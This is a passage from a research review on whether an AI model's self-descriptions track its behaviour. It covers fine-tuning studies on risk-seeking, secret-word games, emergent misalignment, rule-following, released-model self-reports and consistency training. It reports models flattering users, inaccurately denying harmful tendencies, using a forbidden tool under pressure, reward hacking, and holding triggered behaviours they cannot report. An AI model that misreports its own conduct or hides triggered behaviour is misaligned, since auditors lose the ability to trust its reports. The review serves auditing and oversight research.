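Only 1a3orn required the model to come up with the act on its own, and the result depended heavily on whether the model already tended to refuse. The other tests listed the relevant option, which probably makes transfer easier to detect, whereas a user who asks for an essay doesn't remind the model that it may decline.

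The prediction that training on statements leaves actions unchanged is false for at least some models. The Catholic and Gramenist refusals are the main evidence, and the "I don't know" result adds support under tighter controls. The experiments are still consistent with the argument about the loss, because the size of the transfer varied with things the loss on the statements doesn't measure. In the clearest case, Wu and colleagues presented the same sentences as the model's own replies, as another person's thoughts, as entries in a thought record or as examples on a therapy worksheet. In Llama-3.1-8B, the loss on held-out examples fell by similar amounts in all four formats, but the average shift on questionnaire items of kinds not used in training was 22.0 percentage points for the model's own replies and 11.2 for the worksheet.

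Some transfer occurred without a consistency term, which supports the view that shared parameters link what a model says to what it does. There is less support for the claim that this link depends on meaning, because rephrasing alone reversed its direction for universalism in Qwen. The persona explanation could account for Gramenism even though no Gramenists appear in the pretraining text, because many believers do, and a model could combine what it learned about them with a new list of prohibitions. That explanation has also lacked evidence from predictions made in advance. Two such predictions by Wu and colleagues held, but they came from a psychological theory of beliefs about the self, not from an estimate of which personas the models contained.

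A trained model's statements are still not a safe guide to its behaviour. 1a3orn's model trained without the non-moral refusals complied with about two-thirds of the requests that its stated morals condemned, so an auditor who expected its refusals to match its stated views on contraception would usually have been wrong. The datasets also contained no demonstrations that contradicted its stated morals. An assistant's post-training includes many demonstrations, and some may contradict what the assistant says about itself. 1a3orn doesn't claim that refusals in released models come from coherent beliefs, and suspects that many are rote, because developers choose them for a mixture of commercial, safety and ethical reasons that don't form a single worldview.

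## Does training on behaviour change how a model describes itself?

Suppose a developer trains a model to praise weak poems and includes no questions about flattery in the training data. If the model then starts answering "Yes" to "Do you flatter users?", the change must have come through parameters that the poem prompts and the question share. Auditors have particular reason to care whether a model's self-description changes with its behaviour, because developers keep retraining their models, and a true denial of flattery can become false if retraining changes only the behaviour.

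Two prompts are guaranteed to influence each other equally during training only when the steps are small and use plain gradient descent, so only experiments can show how much a model's self-description changes in a real run.

### Risky gambles and a secret word

Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, used GPT-4o to write 500 multiple-choice questions in which one option was riskier, for example a 50% chance of $100 rather than a guaranteed $50. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o to always pick the risky option and another to always pick the safe one. The examples contained no words such as "risk" and no statement of the policy. Both copies saw the same questions, so a consistent difference in how they describe themselves must come from the target answers.

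When the researchers asked each model for one word describing its attitude to risk, the first copy answered "bold" 54% of the time, "aggressive" 23% and "reckless" 20%. The second always answered "cautious". GPT-4o without the training gave a mixture of answers, most often "balanced" and "cautious". The gap between the copies held across seven kinds of question and five repeated training runs, and Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern. For one indirect question, the researchers told the model that risk-seeking agents answer in German and risk-averse ones in French, then asked it about photosynthesis.

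Betley and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on a game called Make Me Say, in which one player steers a conversation to get the other to say a secret word. The first player must not say the word or reveal the goal. The training dialogues stop just before the second player says the word, so it never appears. Models trained with the secret word "bark" still picked it from a list of 100 words with an average probability above 0.9. They did less well on questions about the goal, such as choosing the best of five descriptions of it, but still did better than GPT-4o without this training.

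The risk training also changed how the model described other people. When the researchers asked how risk-seeking "my friend Lucy" was, the model trained on risky choices rated her as risk-seeking too, though less so than itself. Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, suggested in an interview with Owain Evans, a co-author of the paper, that the model's self-description may only reflect a property of its training data, or a learned generalisation that everyone takes risks. Such a description still counts as consistent, since it correctly predicts the model's next gamble, but it could become wrong if something other than those data later changed the behaviour.

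Betley and colleagues almost eliminated the leak of risk-seeking into the model's descriptions of other people by adding questions about six other people, with the original GPT-4o's answers, to the training data. Because the dataset now distinguished the model from other people, the model described people in general much as GPT-4o would, including people who were not in the data, while still describing itself as risk-seeking.

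Another experiment suggests that a model's existing self-description can make it harder for the model to report new behaviour correctly. Betley and colleagues trained models to steer towards one secret word by default and another when the system prompt named a character called Quanta-Lingua. Asked whether "you" or "Quanta-Lingua" would steer towards a given word, the models gave the correct answer a probability of 0.82. The researchers then replaced the wrong option with a tempting invented name, such as "RingBot" for the word "ring". The models still gave "Quanta-Lingua" a probability of 0.40 when it was correct, but gave "you" only 0.18 when that was correct. GPT-4o without the training gave 0.01 in both cases. The researchers speculate that models have preconceptions about themselves and almost none about Quanta-Lingua. If so, a model that has already learned to deny flattery may continue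 to deny it for some time after its reviews have changed.

The results were weaker for behaviour that depends on a trigger. Some models pursued "bark" when the user mentioned a region code starting with 392 and "ring" when it started with 718. They gave a probability of 0.95 to the statement that their behaviour depends in an unusual way on some feature of the user's message. Control models, trained on the same data but with codes unrelated to the words, gave it 0.75, although it was false of them. A "yes" would therefore raise an auditor's estimate that a model has a trigger from 50% to only 56%. The models also could not say which code went with which word, a failure that Betley and colleagues connect to the reversal curse.

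### How little has to change inside the network

Many of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it. The adapted layer computes

output = (W + (α / r) × B × A) × input

where B and A are narrow matrices, α is a scaling constant and r, the rank, limits how many independent directions the addition can push the output in. At rank 1, it can push along only one direction, by an amount that depends on the input.

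In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained adapters for Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, on the risk data. The adapter's additions to the activations lay along almost the same line for a training example and for an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Training a single fixed vector in place of the adapter shifted the model's self-descriptions at least as well. For the adapter trained on safe choices, the output words closest to its direction included "cautious", "lowering" and similar words in several other languages.

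This is a concrete version of the shared feature in the logistic model. A push towards caution makes both the safe gamble and the self-description "cautious" more likely. It might also explain the answers about Lucy, since a push that doesn't depend on the prompt's content would affect those too.

Wang and colleagues also trained the model to take risks only when a trigger was present. It followed this rule almost perfectly on new gambles, but it did worse than the original model when asked whether it had such a trigger. Here the training changed the model's behaviour without teaching the model to describe it accurately.

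Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, tested how small an adapter could be and still lead a model to describe its trained behaviour. With a rank-1 adapter on one layer, models described the behaviour correctly in 100% of answers for risky choices, 85% for insecure code, and 66% and 56% for two secret words in Make Me Say. Much larger adapters on every layer scored 100%, 82%, 72% and 68% on the same tasks. The comparison somewhat favours the small adapter because the researchers report its best layer for each task.

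Bozoukov and colleagues then trained separate copies of one model on risky choices and on insecure code, and extracted the direction of the change in each as a vector. The two vectors were close to perpendicular. Adding the risk vector to a model made it describe its code as insecure in only about 20% of answers, and adding the code vector made it describe itself as risk-seeking in about 10%. They conclude that this kind of self-awareness is specific to each domain.

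That conclusion may go too far. Both vectors came from training on behaviour, so one presumably represents risk and the other insecure code, and there was little reason to expect them to match. The same mechanism could still turn either trait into a self-description. The result does show that training on one behaviour did not make the models better at describing themselves in general. An auditor who confirms that a model accurately describes its appetite for risk has therefore learned little about whether it accurately describes its tendency to flatter.

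### Into misbehaviour and out again

*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* follows GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano, through two rounds of SFT on data that doesn't describe the models. Vaugrante and colleagues first trained the models on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code, then on correct answers or secure code.

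To measure behaviour, they drew ten responses to each of 320 prompts written to provoke harmful replies and kept the one GPT-4.1 judged most harmful. To measure self-description, they asked the models whether they were harmful in four formats, including a forced choice, a numerical scale and an indirect question like the one about German and French. The table gives averages over the three model sizes, on scales from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The original models scored close to zero on both.

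| Training so far | Harmfulness of responses | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Wrong, then correct, trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Insecure, then secure, code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Self-ratings rose and fell with behaviour, with a rank correlation of 0.79 across 15 models. The two scales measure different things, so equal numbers would not prove a self-description accurate. However, training on correct trivia answers (second row) cut harmfulness by about two-fifths but self-rated harmfulness by more than three-quarters. The full-sized model had mostly recovered, with a harmfulness of 0.18, which implies an average of roughly 0.55 for mini and nano. Someone who relied on the self-ratings would have thought these smaller models were almost fully repaired.

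One possible explanation comes from the training data. A model that gives correct answers resembles a trustworthy assistant, which would call itself harmless. If the model's self-description follows this general impression, it can recover before the model stops giving harmful replies to provocative prompts. The researchers caution that the models may have learned to call themselves misaligned as one more behaviour, without examining anything. The choice of data also matters, since Weckauff and colleagues found that models trained on some other harmful datasets still identified with an aligned system.

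### A rule the model follows but does not list

Risk and harmfulness are broad traits with familiar names, but developers also train models to follow narrow rules. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) studied an artificial rule of this kind. Agarwal had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write recipes for 900 dishes, replaced garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar with fixed substitutes, and fine-tuned the model on the edited recipes. The fine-tuned model then wrote recipes for 100 new dishes, and 94% of them contained none of the five ingredients.

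But the model rarely reported the rule. For each dish, Agarwal asked it to list the ingredients it would use, then those a traditional chef would add but it would avoid. On average it named 0.16 of the five banned ingredients, down from 0.48 before training. The original model had no such rule, so the earlier figure doesn't reflect knowledge of one, but training on the behaviour still moved the answer in the wrong direction.

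The model also became worse at describing other cooks. Before training, 93% of its answers about what a professional chef would use named at least one banned ingredient, but afterwards only 36% did. Agarwal infers that it had learned to suppress certain words regardless of who was cooking. A model that avoids the word "garlic" can't easily report that it avoids garlic, so learning to follow the rule interferes with stating it.

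The models in Make Me Say also avoided saying their word but could pick it from a list. One possible reason is the size of the training error. "Garlic" is likely in a recipe, so removing it from the targets produces a large gradient against it, whereas "bark" was already unlikely in most of those conversations.

Agarwal argues that the model still had access to the rule, because its answers about which ingredients it would personally use matched its recipes 87.8% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret. In the same test, the model left garlic out of only 19% of its recipes, which is inconsistent with its writing 94% of its recipes without any of the banned ingredients. Guessing only from how often each ingredient appeared would also have been right 77.4% of the time.

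Agarwal added 20 self-descriptions to the dataset, about 2% of the total, in which the model named all five ingredients, but the score stayed at 0.16. The experiment used one small model and one set of rules, and a larger share of self-descriptions might have worked.

### Explanations that follow a drifting model

The models so far had little or no practice at describing themselves. Guo and colleagues gave theirs a great deal, but always with descriptions of how the original model behaved, and then tested whether the explanations kept up as the behaviour changed. Their objective is

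L = average of −log p(e | q) + λ × average of KL(p₀(y | x) ‖ p(y | x))

Here x is an ordinary prompt, such as a multiple-choice question with a hint, and y is its answer. The prompt q repeats x and asks how the answer would change without the hint, and e is an explanation written from the original model's recorded answers. p₀ denotes the original model's probabilities, and λ, usually 1, weights the penalty for departing from them.

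This objective, like the plain SFT loss, has no consistency term. A model that fitted both parts perfectly would be consistent, but only because the data match the original model's explanations with its behaviour. The informative cases are the held-out questions on which the behaviour has changed.

For example, the original model might answer A with the hint and B without it, while the trained model answers B both times. According to the recorded explanation, removing the hint would change the answer to B. Cross-entropy on that explanation would therefore penalise the trained model for the accurate explanation that its own answer would not change.

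On questions of this kind, the trained model's explanation matched its new behaviour rather than the old in 63% to 82% of cases, depending on the task. Across all held-out questions in the hint task, its explanations matched its own behaviour 88% of the time and the original model's behaviour 78.5% of the time. The original model, given a few examples in its prompt but no training, explained itself correctly only 14–18% of the time across the three tasks.

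To test whether the new behaviour was simply easier to explain, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen3-8B on the drifted model's behaviour and explanations. The copy's explanations fitted the drifted model's behaviour only 78.5% of the time, compared with 88% for the drifted model's own. The drifted model was accurate both when its answer would change and when it would not, so it was not just repeating a stock reply. The effect also appeared in four other models, the largest with 32 billion parameters.

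### When the coupling appears

The coupling reversed without the penalty that had kept the model's behaviour closer to the original's. During training, the model's hinted and unhinted answers both matched the original's about 86% of the time with the penalty and 54% without it. Guo and colleagues therefore propose that explanations couple to current behaviour when most training explanations are true of the model at that moment.

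They tested this by writing new explanations at every step and making a fixed share of them wrong. Coupling appeared when at least 70% were right. At 60% or below, the explanations no longer fitted either the current or the original model well. But coupling persisted when the researchers replaced all of Qwen's explanations with ones written for a Llama model, which agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of examples. Qwen's accuracy about itself fell from 88% to 69%, yet its explanations still fitted its own behaviour best. Perhaps another model's explanations do less damage than random errors because they are still systematic. The 70% threshold may not apply elsewhere, because the test with wrong explanations used five times the usual learning rate. At the usual rate, the errors had too little effect.

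Changing the learning rate gave the clearest evidence against the hypothesis. At the lowest rate, 0.000005, there was no coupling. As the rate rose to 0.0001, behaviour moved further from the original, which under the hypothesis should have weakened the coupling. The explanations became less accurate overall, but their fit to the original model fell faster than their fit to the current one, so the gap between the two grew. Guo and colleagues suggest that large steps may push the model to reuse the circuits that produce its answers, but they leave the question open.

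Coupling also depended on the size of the LoRA adapter. It was absent up to rank 80, appeared at rank 96 and grew up to rank 256. Behaviour drifted with the smaller adapters too, so a lack of drift can't explain why they showed no coupling. A rank-1 adapter was enough for Bozoukov and colleagues because "bold" is a suitable answer for any gamble. An explanation of how a hint affects one question has to vary from question to question, which seems to require a larger change to the network.

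Guo and colleagues also tested the case closest to a developer adding new behaviour later. Alongside the usual training, they trained the model to answer nonsense questions about invented sciences, but included no explanations for those questions. The model then explained its behaviour correctly 90.5% of the time on those questions and 79.8% on new nonsense questions. A model that had learned to explain itself but had never seen the nonsense predicted these explanations no better than chance. The explanations also matched changes in behaviour caused by more realistic data, including warm, empathetic conversations of a kind that makes models more sycophantic.

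### What the shared prompt contributes

These results depend on having the original question in the prompt. In the nonsense task, for instance, to work out how it would answer without the hint, a model could just answer the question. Evans makes the same point in the interview with Filan about his earlier experiment on self-prediction. A model that sees the original prompt inside the question can compute some of the same representations it would use to answer that prompt.

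The activation-copying test by Guo and colleagues supports this account. The correlation between a copy's effects on the answer and on the explanation was 0.20 in the original model, 0.527 after explanation training without the penalty, and 0.89 with it. Explanation training therefore brought the processes of answering and explaining closer together, especially with the penalty.

However, that test used the answer the model gives with the hint. A correct explanation also depends on the answer it would give without the hint, and the evidence linking explanations to that answer is weaker. Copying from questions where the answer changes to questions where it doesn't changed this second answer and the explanation together, but copying in the opposite direction showed no such relation. The effects were also at most about half as large. Guo and colleagues can't explain the asymmetry and note that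 this version of the test is noisier because the prompts no longer share the tokens being copied.

To answer "Do you flatter users?" accurately, the model needs some summary of how it treats poems in general, and training on reviews has to update that summary. The experiments with gambles and with GPT-4.1 show that such updates can happen for broad traits. Guo and colleagues show that explanations can follow behaviour in detail, but only when the case is in the prompt and the model has practised explaining such cases. None of these experiments produced the detailed, current account of cases outside the prompt that an auditor would want.

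### What this does to the argument about the loss

The results refute a strong version of the argument, that an objective without a consistency term cannot make descriptions follow behaviour. Descriptions still followed behaviour in Betley and colleagues' experiment, where the loss never involved a self-description, and in Guo and colleagues', where the recorded explanations favoured descriptions of the model's old behaviour.

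The experiments support the weaker claim, that such an objective does not guarantee agreement between a model's self-descriptions and its actions, better than the derivation alone could. Guo and colleagues obtained or lost coupling by changing the weight of a penalty, the learning rate or the rank of an adapter, none of which adds a term that compares an explanation with an action. Wang and colleagues trained a conditional habit that the model could not report, and Agarwal's training made a rule harder for the model to state.

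A developer who retrains a model on new poem reviews therefore can't assume that its old answer about flattery has become false, or that the model has updated it. The developer can't tell either from the fall in training loss, because the loss measures only how well the model has learned the reviews.

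## How well self-descriptions predict behaviour in released models

The fine-tuning experiments changed one thing in a model and measured the effect. A released model has gone through many such changes, and outsiders rarely know what data went into them. They can still measure how consistent the finished model's self-descriptions are with its behaviour by asking it about itself and then recording what it does.

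### Personality questionnaires

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two questionnaires that psychologists use on people. One measures the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and the other self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals.

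The models then did five behavioural tasks. In a card game, the model was told that a bad card would lose it points and end the game, then chose how many of 32 cards to turn over. To measure sycophancy, the researchers asked for a yes-or-no answer to a moral dilemma, asked again with a user arguing for the opposite answer, and counted how often the model switched. The other tasks measured stereotyping, overconfidence, and whether the model gave the same confidence rating when it saw its answer again.

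The 27 runs of each model varied the system prompt and the randomness of sampling. About 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction that studies of people would predict, compared with 50% expected by chance. Across all associations, significant or not, Qwen3 235B matched the human direction 82% of the time and was the only model clearly above chance.

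Chance alone would make only 5% or 10% of the associations significant at the usual thresholds, so the self-ratings may carry some information about behaviour. But someone who learns that a model rates itself as agreeable can't tell whether to expect more sycophancy or less. The test is also hard to pass because it compares runs of the same model. Han and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models give much steadier self-ratings than base models, which leaves less variation for behaviour to correlate with.

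They also prompted the models to adopt an agreeable persona, then used logistic regression to predict from a model's scores whether it had received this prompt. The coefficient for self-rated agreeableness was between 3.6 and 4.4, depending on the wording of the persona, and the coefficient for sycophancy was between −0.05 and 0.32. (A coefficient of 1 multiplies the odds that the model had received the prompt by 2.7 for each standard deviation of the score.) A self-regulation persona likewise raised self-rated self-regulation but had no significant effect on risk-taking. If a persona governs both what a model says and what it does, both should have changed. However, an agreeable character might still hold firm on a moral dilemma.

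The questionnaires may be partly to blame for the failure. Even in people, broad traits rarely correlate with a specific behaviour above 0.20. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models about the behaviour itself, for example whether they intended to flip cards carefully in a card game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the answers correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average across the card game, sycophancy and honesty, about the same as in studies of people. The best Big Five traits correlated at only 0.06 to 0.07.

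But in that design the model's answers are part of the prompt when it acts, which is the case where an ordinary next-token loss does relate a description to an action. When Kocielnik and colleagues moved the task to a separate conversation, the correlation collapsed for sycophancy but persisted for honesty and stereotyping. For stereotyping, though, the correlation was negative. Within a single conversation, stated intention to avoid bias correlated with unbiased behaviour at −0.59, so stronger intentions went with more stereotyped answers. The researchers count this as coherent because people can show a similar reversal, but an auditor who took the stated intention as a self-description would be misled.

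Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, based a questionnaire on habits of language models, such as refusing too much and adding unrequested disclaimers, rather than on human traits. People and language models then rated 2,500 samples of the models' behaviour. The two groups of raters agreed fairly well, at 0.51, but the models' self-reports correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09. Verbosity was a partial exception, at 0.40. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), which derived its test scenarios from the questionnaire statements, also found that self-reports predicted behaviour poorly.

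### Predicting rates, and the generic control

Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict how often they would behave in certain ways. Their nine evaluations cover sycophancy, demographic bias, lying under pressure, forbidden tool use and several other behaviours. They tested six small to mid-sized models, plus three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) with reasoning on and off, which gives 12 entries.

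Each evaluation has several conditions, such as the academic subjects in the sycophancy test. The researchers measured how often the behaviour occurred in each condition and correlated those rates with the rates the model had predicted. A model that predicts the same rate everywhere scores zero. The table gives average correlations.

| What the predictor saw | The model, about itself | The model, about AI agents in general | Other models, about themselves |
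|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

Without the other two columns, +0.24 would look like modest self-knowledge. To see why the generic question is necessary, suppose AI assistants in general praise 10% of weak proofs, 30% of weak business plans and 60% of weak poems. A model might learn these figures from text about assistants and give them as its own. If its actual rates are 20%, 30% and 50%, the correlation is 0.997, although the model has used no information about itself. If its actual rates are 50%, 30% and 20%, the correlation for the same answers is −0.95. When asked about assistants in general, the model gives the same figures again, which reveals where they came from.

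An auditor could get such a generic answer from any other assistant. The study's best predictor of a target model's behaviour was the average measured behaviour of the other models, with a correlation of +0.53.

Blandfort and Pawar ran other tests of self-knowledge. When they showed a model its own measured rates on some conditions and asked it to predict the rest, it scored +0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, given the same record, scored +0.28. They also compared each model's answers about the exact items with every model's behaviour. The answers scored +0.27 against the behaviour of the model that gave them and +0.25 against that of the other models. Frontier models did not describe themselves detectably better than smaller ones, though the confidence interval does not rule out a modest improvement.

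These results mean little where all models behave alike, because then there is almost nothing specific to the model for it to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much there is with

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

where r is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. With r = 0.6 and c = 0.9, the share is 0.56. It was about 0.04 for a test of factual knowledge and about 0.97 for a test in which the model works as an airline agent and customers press it to break the rules. On the airline test, models that saw the items predicted their own violations at only +0.11. However, they saw only the opening of a long interaction, which would be hard for anyone to forecast.

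After the researchers removed what the other models' behaviour already predicted, a model's answers about the exact items still correlated with its behaviour, at +0.12 overall and +0.21 for sycophancy. This small remainder might be self-knowledge, but it could also come from reading the items well, which requires no self-knowledge. Answers based on a description alone added nothing detectable.

### Denials and the flattering bias

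In PropensityBench, one of the nine evaluations, a model works under increasing pressure with access to a tool it is not supposed to use. All the models, when asked how often they would use the tool, answered zero for every condition. GPT-5.5's answer was accurate in all ten test conditions, with or without reasoning. Among the models whose behaviour varied enough to score, the actual rate averaged 42 percentage points above the stated zero. Because all the models gave the same answer, an auditor cannot use it to tell which of them would use the tool.

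Blandfort and Pawar's correlations leave out the pairs of model and evaluation in which the behaviour never occurred, because there was no variation to predict. The average correlation of +0.04 therefore excludes cases where a model correctly said it would never show the behaviour, and it does not measure the share of self-descriptions that are accurate.

Models also rated themselves more favourably than they rated AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, models that saw only a description of the evaluation estimated their own rate at 15 percentage points below the rate for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when they saw the exact items. On the knowledge test, where a high rate is good, they estimated a higher rate for themselves.

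The wording of the question explains some of this. In a follow-up on six models, 72% of the answers about "you" were exactly zero, against 49% when only the subject was changed to a generic agent. Asking a model whether it would do something invites a statement of policy, while asking how often AI agents do it invites an estimate. Blandfort and Pawar recommend the generic question as less biased, which it is on average, but it was no more accurate in individual cases. From a description alone, its typical error was 27 percentage points, compared with 25 for the question about the model itself. On reward hacking, where a model can earn points by choosing an answer it believes is wrong, the generic answers were 31 points too high and the self-descriptions only 2 points too low.

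### Training a model on its own record

If models lack information about their own behaviour, a developer could try to supply it through SFT. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often four models answered "yes" to groups of similar questions, then fine-tuned each model to state its own rates. They tested the models on how much more or less often they endorse a behaviour when endorsing it means saying "yes" rather than "no". This gap varies a good deal between models, so general knowledge about models is little help in predicting it.

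On 40 held-out categories, all four models predicted their own gaps better after training. For example, the correlation rose from 0.76 to 0.95 for Gemma-4-31B and from −0.17 to 0.72 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. But the training also changed the gaps, by an average of 0.27 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.04 to 0.12 in the others. The targets therefore described each model as it was before training. A developer could measure the gaps again and retrain, but the second round might also change the behaviour.

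Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the tuned Llama's self-descriptions partly reflect its behaviour before tuning. Their table supports this better for Qwen2.5-72B, whose predictions correlate at 0.95 with its old behaviour and 0.85 with its new behaviour. Llama's predictions correlate at 0.74 with its old behaviour and 0.93 with its new behaviour, which looks more like the coupling Guo and colleagues found.

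The improvement was narrow. On the demographic bias evaluation, the correlation between Gemma's self-descriptions and its behaviour rose by 0.41. Part of that rise came from training having made Gemma behave more like other models, and so easier to predict from them. Subtracting this effect leaves a rise of 0.29. The correlation did not improve consistently across the four models on sycophancy or factual knowledge.

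The researchers also trained models to predict features of their next response to a single prompt, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy on new prompts rose from 46% to 74%, but the correlation for its general self-descriptions rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Blandfort and Pawar's hypothesis resembles Evans's point that a model with the original prompt in its context can draw on what it computes to answer that prompt. They add that no single pass through the network computes a rate over many prompts, such as how often the model flatters users.

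### Where stated preferences predict choices

Some researchers get better results by asking what a model prefers. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues tested whether models' preferences among entities predict their donation advice, refusals and task performance. Blandfort and Pawar cite this among studies in which stated preferences or values predict behaviour in particular settings. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models persisted for different lengths of time at a task that led to a donation, depending on who would receive the money.

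A model may be able to report a preference more accurately than a habit. To say which of two charities it prefers, it only has to respond to their names, which would also appear in a later request for advice, whereas to report a habit it has to summarise its conduct over many conversations. Stated preferences should therefore predict behaviour better the closer the test is to the original question. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), preference rankings fitted to some of a model's choices between pairs of outcomes predicted 94% of its other choices, but the paper also reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour.

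The size of the gap between stated values and choices also depends on how researchers ask. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 24 models endorsed with their choices in specific dilemmas. Letting the models stay neutral when stating their values greatly improved the correlation with their forced choices. When the models could also abstain from the choices, so many did that the correlation fell to around zero or below.

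According to Blandfort and Pawar, studies on both sides lack a baseline that leaves out the model under test. Suppose every assistant prefers a famine charity to a tobacco lobby and recommends donating to the charity. Each model's stated preference then predicts its advice, but any other model's stated preference would predict it equally well. The studies that found self-descriptions predictive may therefore have found real consistency that isn't specific to the model tested.

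### What a gap says about the loss

We would expect these weak correlations if the missing consistency term mattered in practice. Blandfort and Pawar explain them similarly, writing that nothing in pretraining or preference tuning rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies. But they measured released models, which have usually had reinforcement learning as well as SFT, so the gap between self-description and behaviour can't be attributed to cross-entropy alone.

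For example, an assistant might accurately deny flattering users after SFT, then learn to flatter them from a reward based on their ratings. Or it might have learned the denial from demonstrations that portrayed an ideal assistant, in which case the data is at fault. Or a later stage might have rewarded firm denials of any harmful behaviour, whether or not they were true. In all three cases, an auditor who asked the assistant whether it flatters users would get the same false "No".

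Han and colleagues come closest to separating the training stages, because they gave the questionnaires to six base models and their instruction-tuned versions. However, they ran the behavioural tasks only on instruction-tuned models, and their comparison treats SFT and later preference training as one step. To find the stage at which the gap appears, researchers would have to give a model the same questions and tasks after every stage, which is possible for open models whose developers publish intermediate versions.

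Even if a gap between a model's self-descriptions and its actions first appeared during SFT, the cause could be the examples and not the loss. To find out, a researcher would have to train on the same examples with and without a loss term that compares descriptions with actions.

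## What changes when a consistency term is added

If self-descriptions and actions disagree because the loss never compares them, adding a term that compares them should make them agree more than the same training without that term. Pres and colleagues test this with Self-CTRL, a training method built on the consistency function they define in *Position*.

### Scoring two outputs together

A consistency function, written φ, takes two prompts and the model's responses to both, and returns a higher score for responses that fit together. For the flattery example, φ could be 0 for "No" with criticism or "Yes" with praise, and −1 for the other two combinations. The model produces each response without seeing the other, and training tries to raise the average score:

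average of φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂), with y₁ drawn from p(y | x₁) and y₂ from p(y | x₂)

With these scores, the average is the expected agreement minus 1. It is −0.82 for the model that denied flattery but praised poems and −0.18 for the model that denied flattery and criticised poems, although their SFT losses were equal. The mixed derivative with respect to the two prompts' logits is 2s(1 − s)c(1 − c), which is zero only if the model is certain of one of its responses.

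In *Position*, Pres and colleagues describe three ways to combine φ with an ordinary loss. One is a hard constraint, under which training seeks the model with the lowest loss among those that satisfy φ. In the flattery example, perfect agreement requires s and c to be both 1 or both 0. If the dataset pairs "No" with praise, every allowed model gives one of the targets a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite. Gradient training can't easily enforce a hard constraint, so developers instead apply it when the model generates text, by discarding responses that break it. For self-descriptions, the software would have to check each new poem review against answers the model gave in other conversations.

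A weighted penalty adds the disagreement to the ordinary loss. With the targets "No" and praise, the objective is

L = −log s − log (1 − c) + λ × (1 − agreement)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is 1 or less, the ideal minimiser still denies flattery every time and praises every poem, as if there were no penalty. If λ is 10, two solutions tie for the lowest value. One model always denies flattery and praises only 10% of poems, and the other always praises poems and denies flattery only 10% of the time. The penalty favours agreement but doesn't determine whether the model should change what it says or what it does.

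Projection finds the distribution satisfying φ that is closest in KL divergence to the model's current distribution, and moves the model towards it. In practice, researchers usually sample responses from the model, keep those that satisfy φ and run SFT on them.

### Filtering for pairs that agree

Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) give an early example of this filtering in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*. They noticed that ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but replied "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. They call the first prompt a generator query and the second a validator query. A model that approved every answer would pass a simple consistency test. To prevent this, they sometimes asked the generator for a wrong answer, and in other tasks they had the validator choose between two options in random order. GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the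 time.

Li and colleagues sampled answers and verdicts from Alpaca-30B, an open instruction-tuned model, and discarded the pairs that disagreed. They then fine-tuned the model on the rest with the ordinary loss:

−log p(answer | generator query) − log p(verdict | validator query)

Average consistency over six tasks rose from 65% to 86% after one round and 94% after three. A control model, fine-tuned on generated pairs without the filter, stayed at 63%. Both models were trained with the same loss function, which had no consistency term, so the difference came from which pairs the researchers kept. This supports the claim that agreement can come from the data.

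The validator query includes the generator's answer, but the question about flattery contains no review. Filtering works less directly for the flattery question because supervised fine-tuning (SFT) splits each pair into two separate examples.

Suppose a model answers "No" 90% of the time when asked whether it flatters, and criticises weak poems 20% of the time. Of the pairs it generates, 18% combine "No" with criticism and 8% combine "Yes" with praise. The filter discards the other 74%. Of the pairs that remain, 69% combine "No" with criticism. A model that fits these data perfectly gives each of those responses 69% of the time, but it draws the two independently. Its answer therefore matches its behaviour only 57% of the time, up from 26%, even though the two matched in every training pair. Two more rounds of sampling, filtering and training raise the figure to 72% and then 93%.

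If the model had started by criticising only 5% of weak poems, "Yes" with praise would have been the more common consistent pair. The first round would have cut denials from 90% to 32% and raised criticism to 32%. Later rounds would have pushed both towards zero, leaving a model that flatters and admits it. With denials at 90%, the tipping point is a criticism rate of 10%. The filter, like the weighted penalty, has two possible outcomes, and here the starting model determines which one occurs.

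### How Self-CTRL compares words with actions

Self-CTRL applies the penalty approach through reinforcement learning, with a question about a class of requests as one prompt and a request from that class as the other. The update for one pair of responses is in the direction

φ × (gradient of log p(description) + gradient of log p(response))

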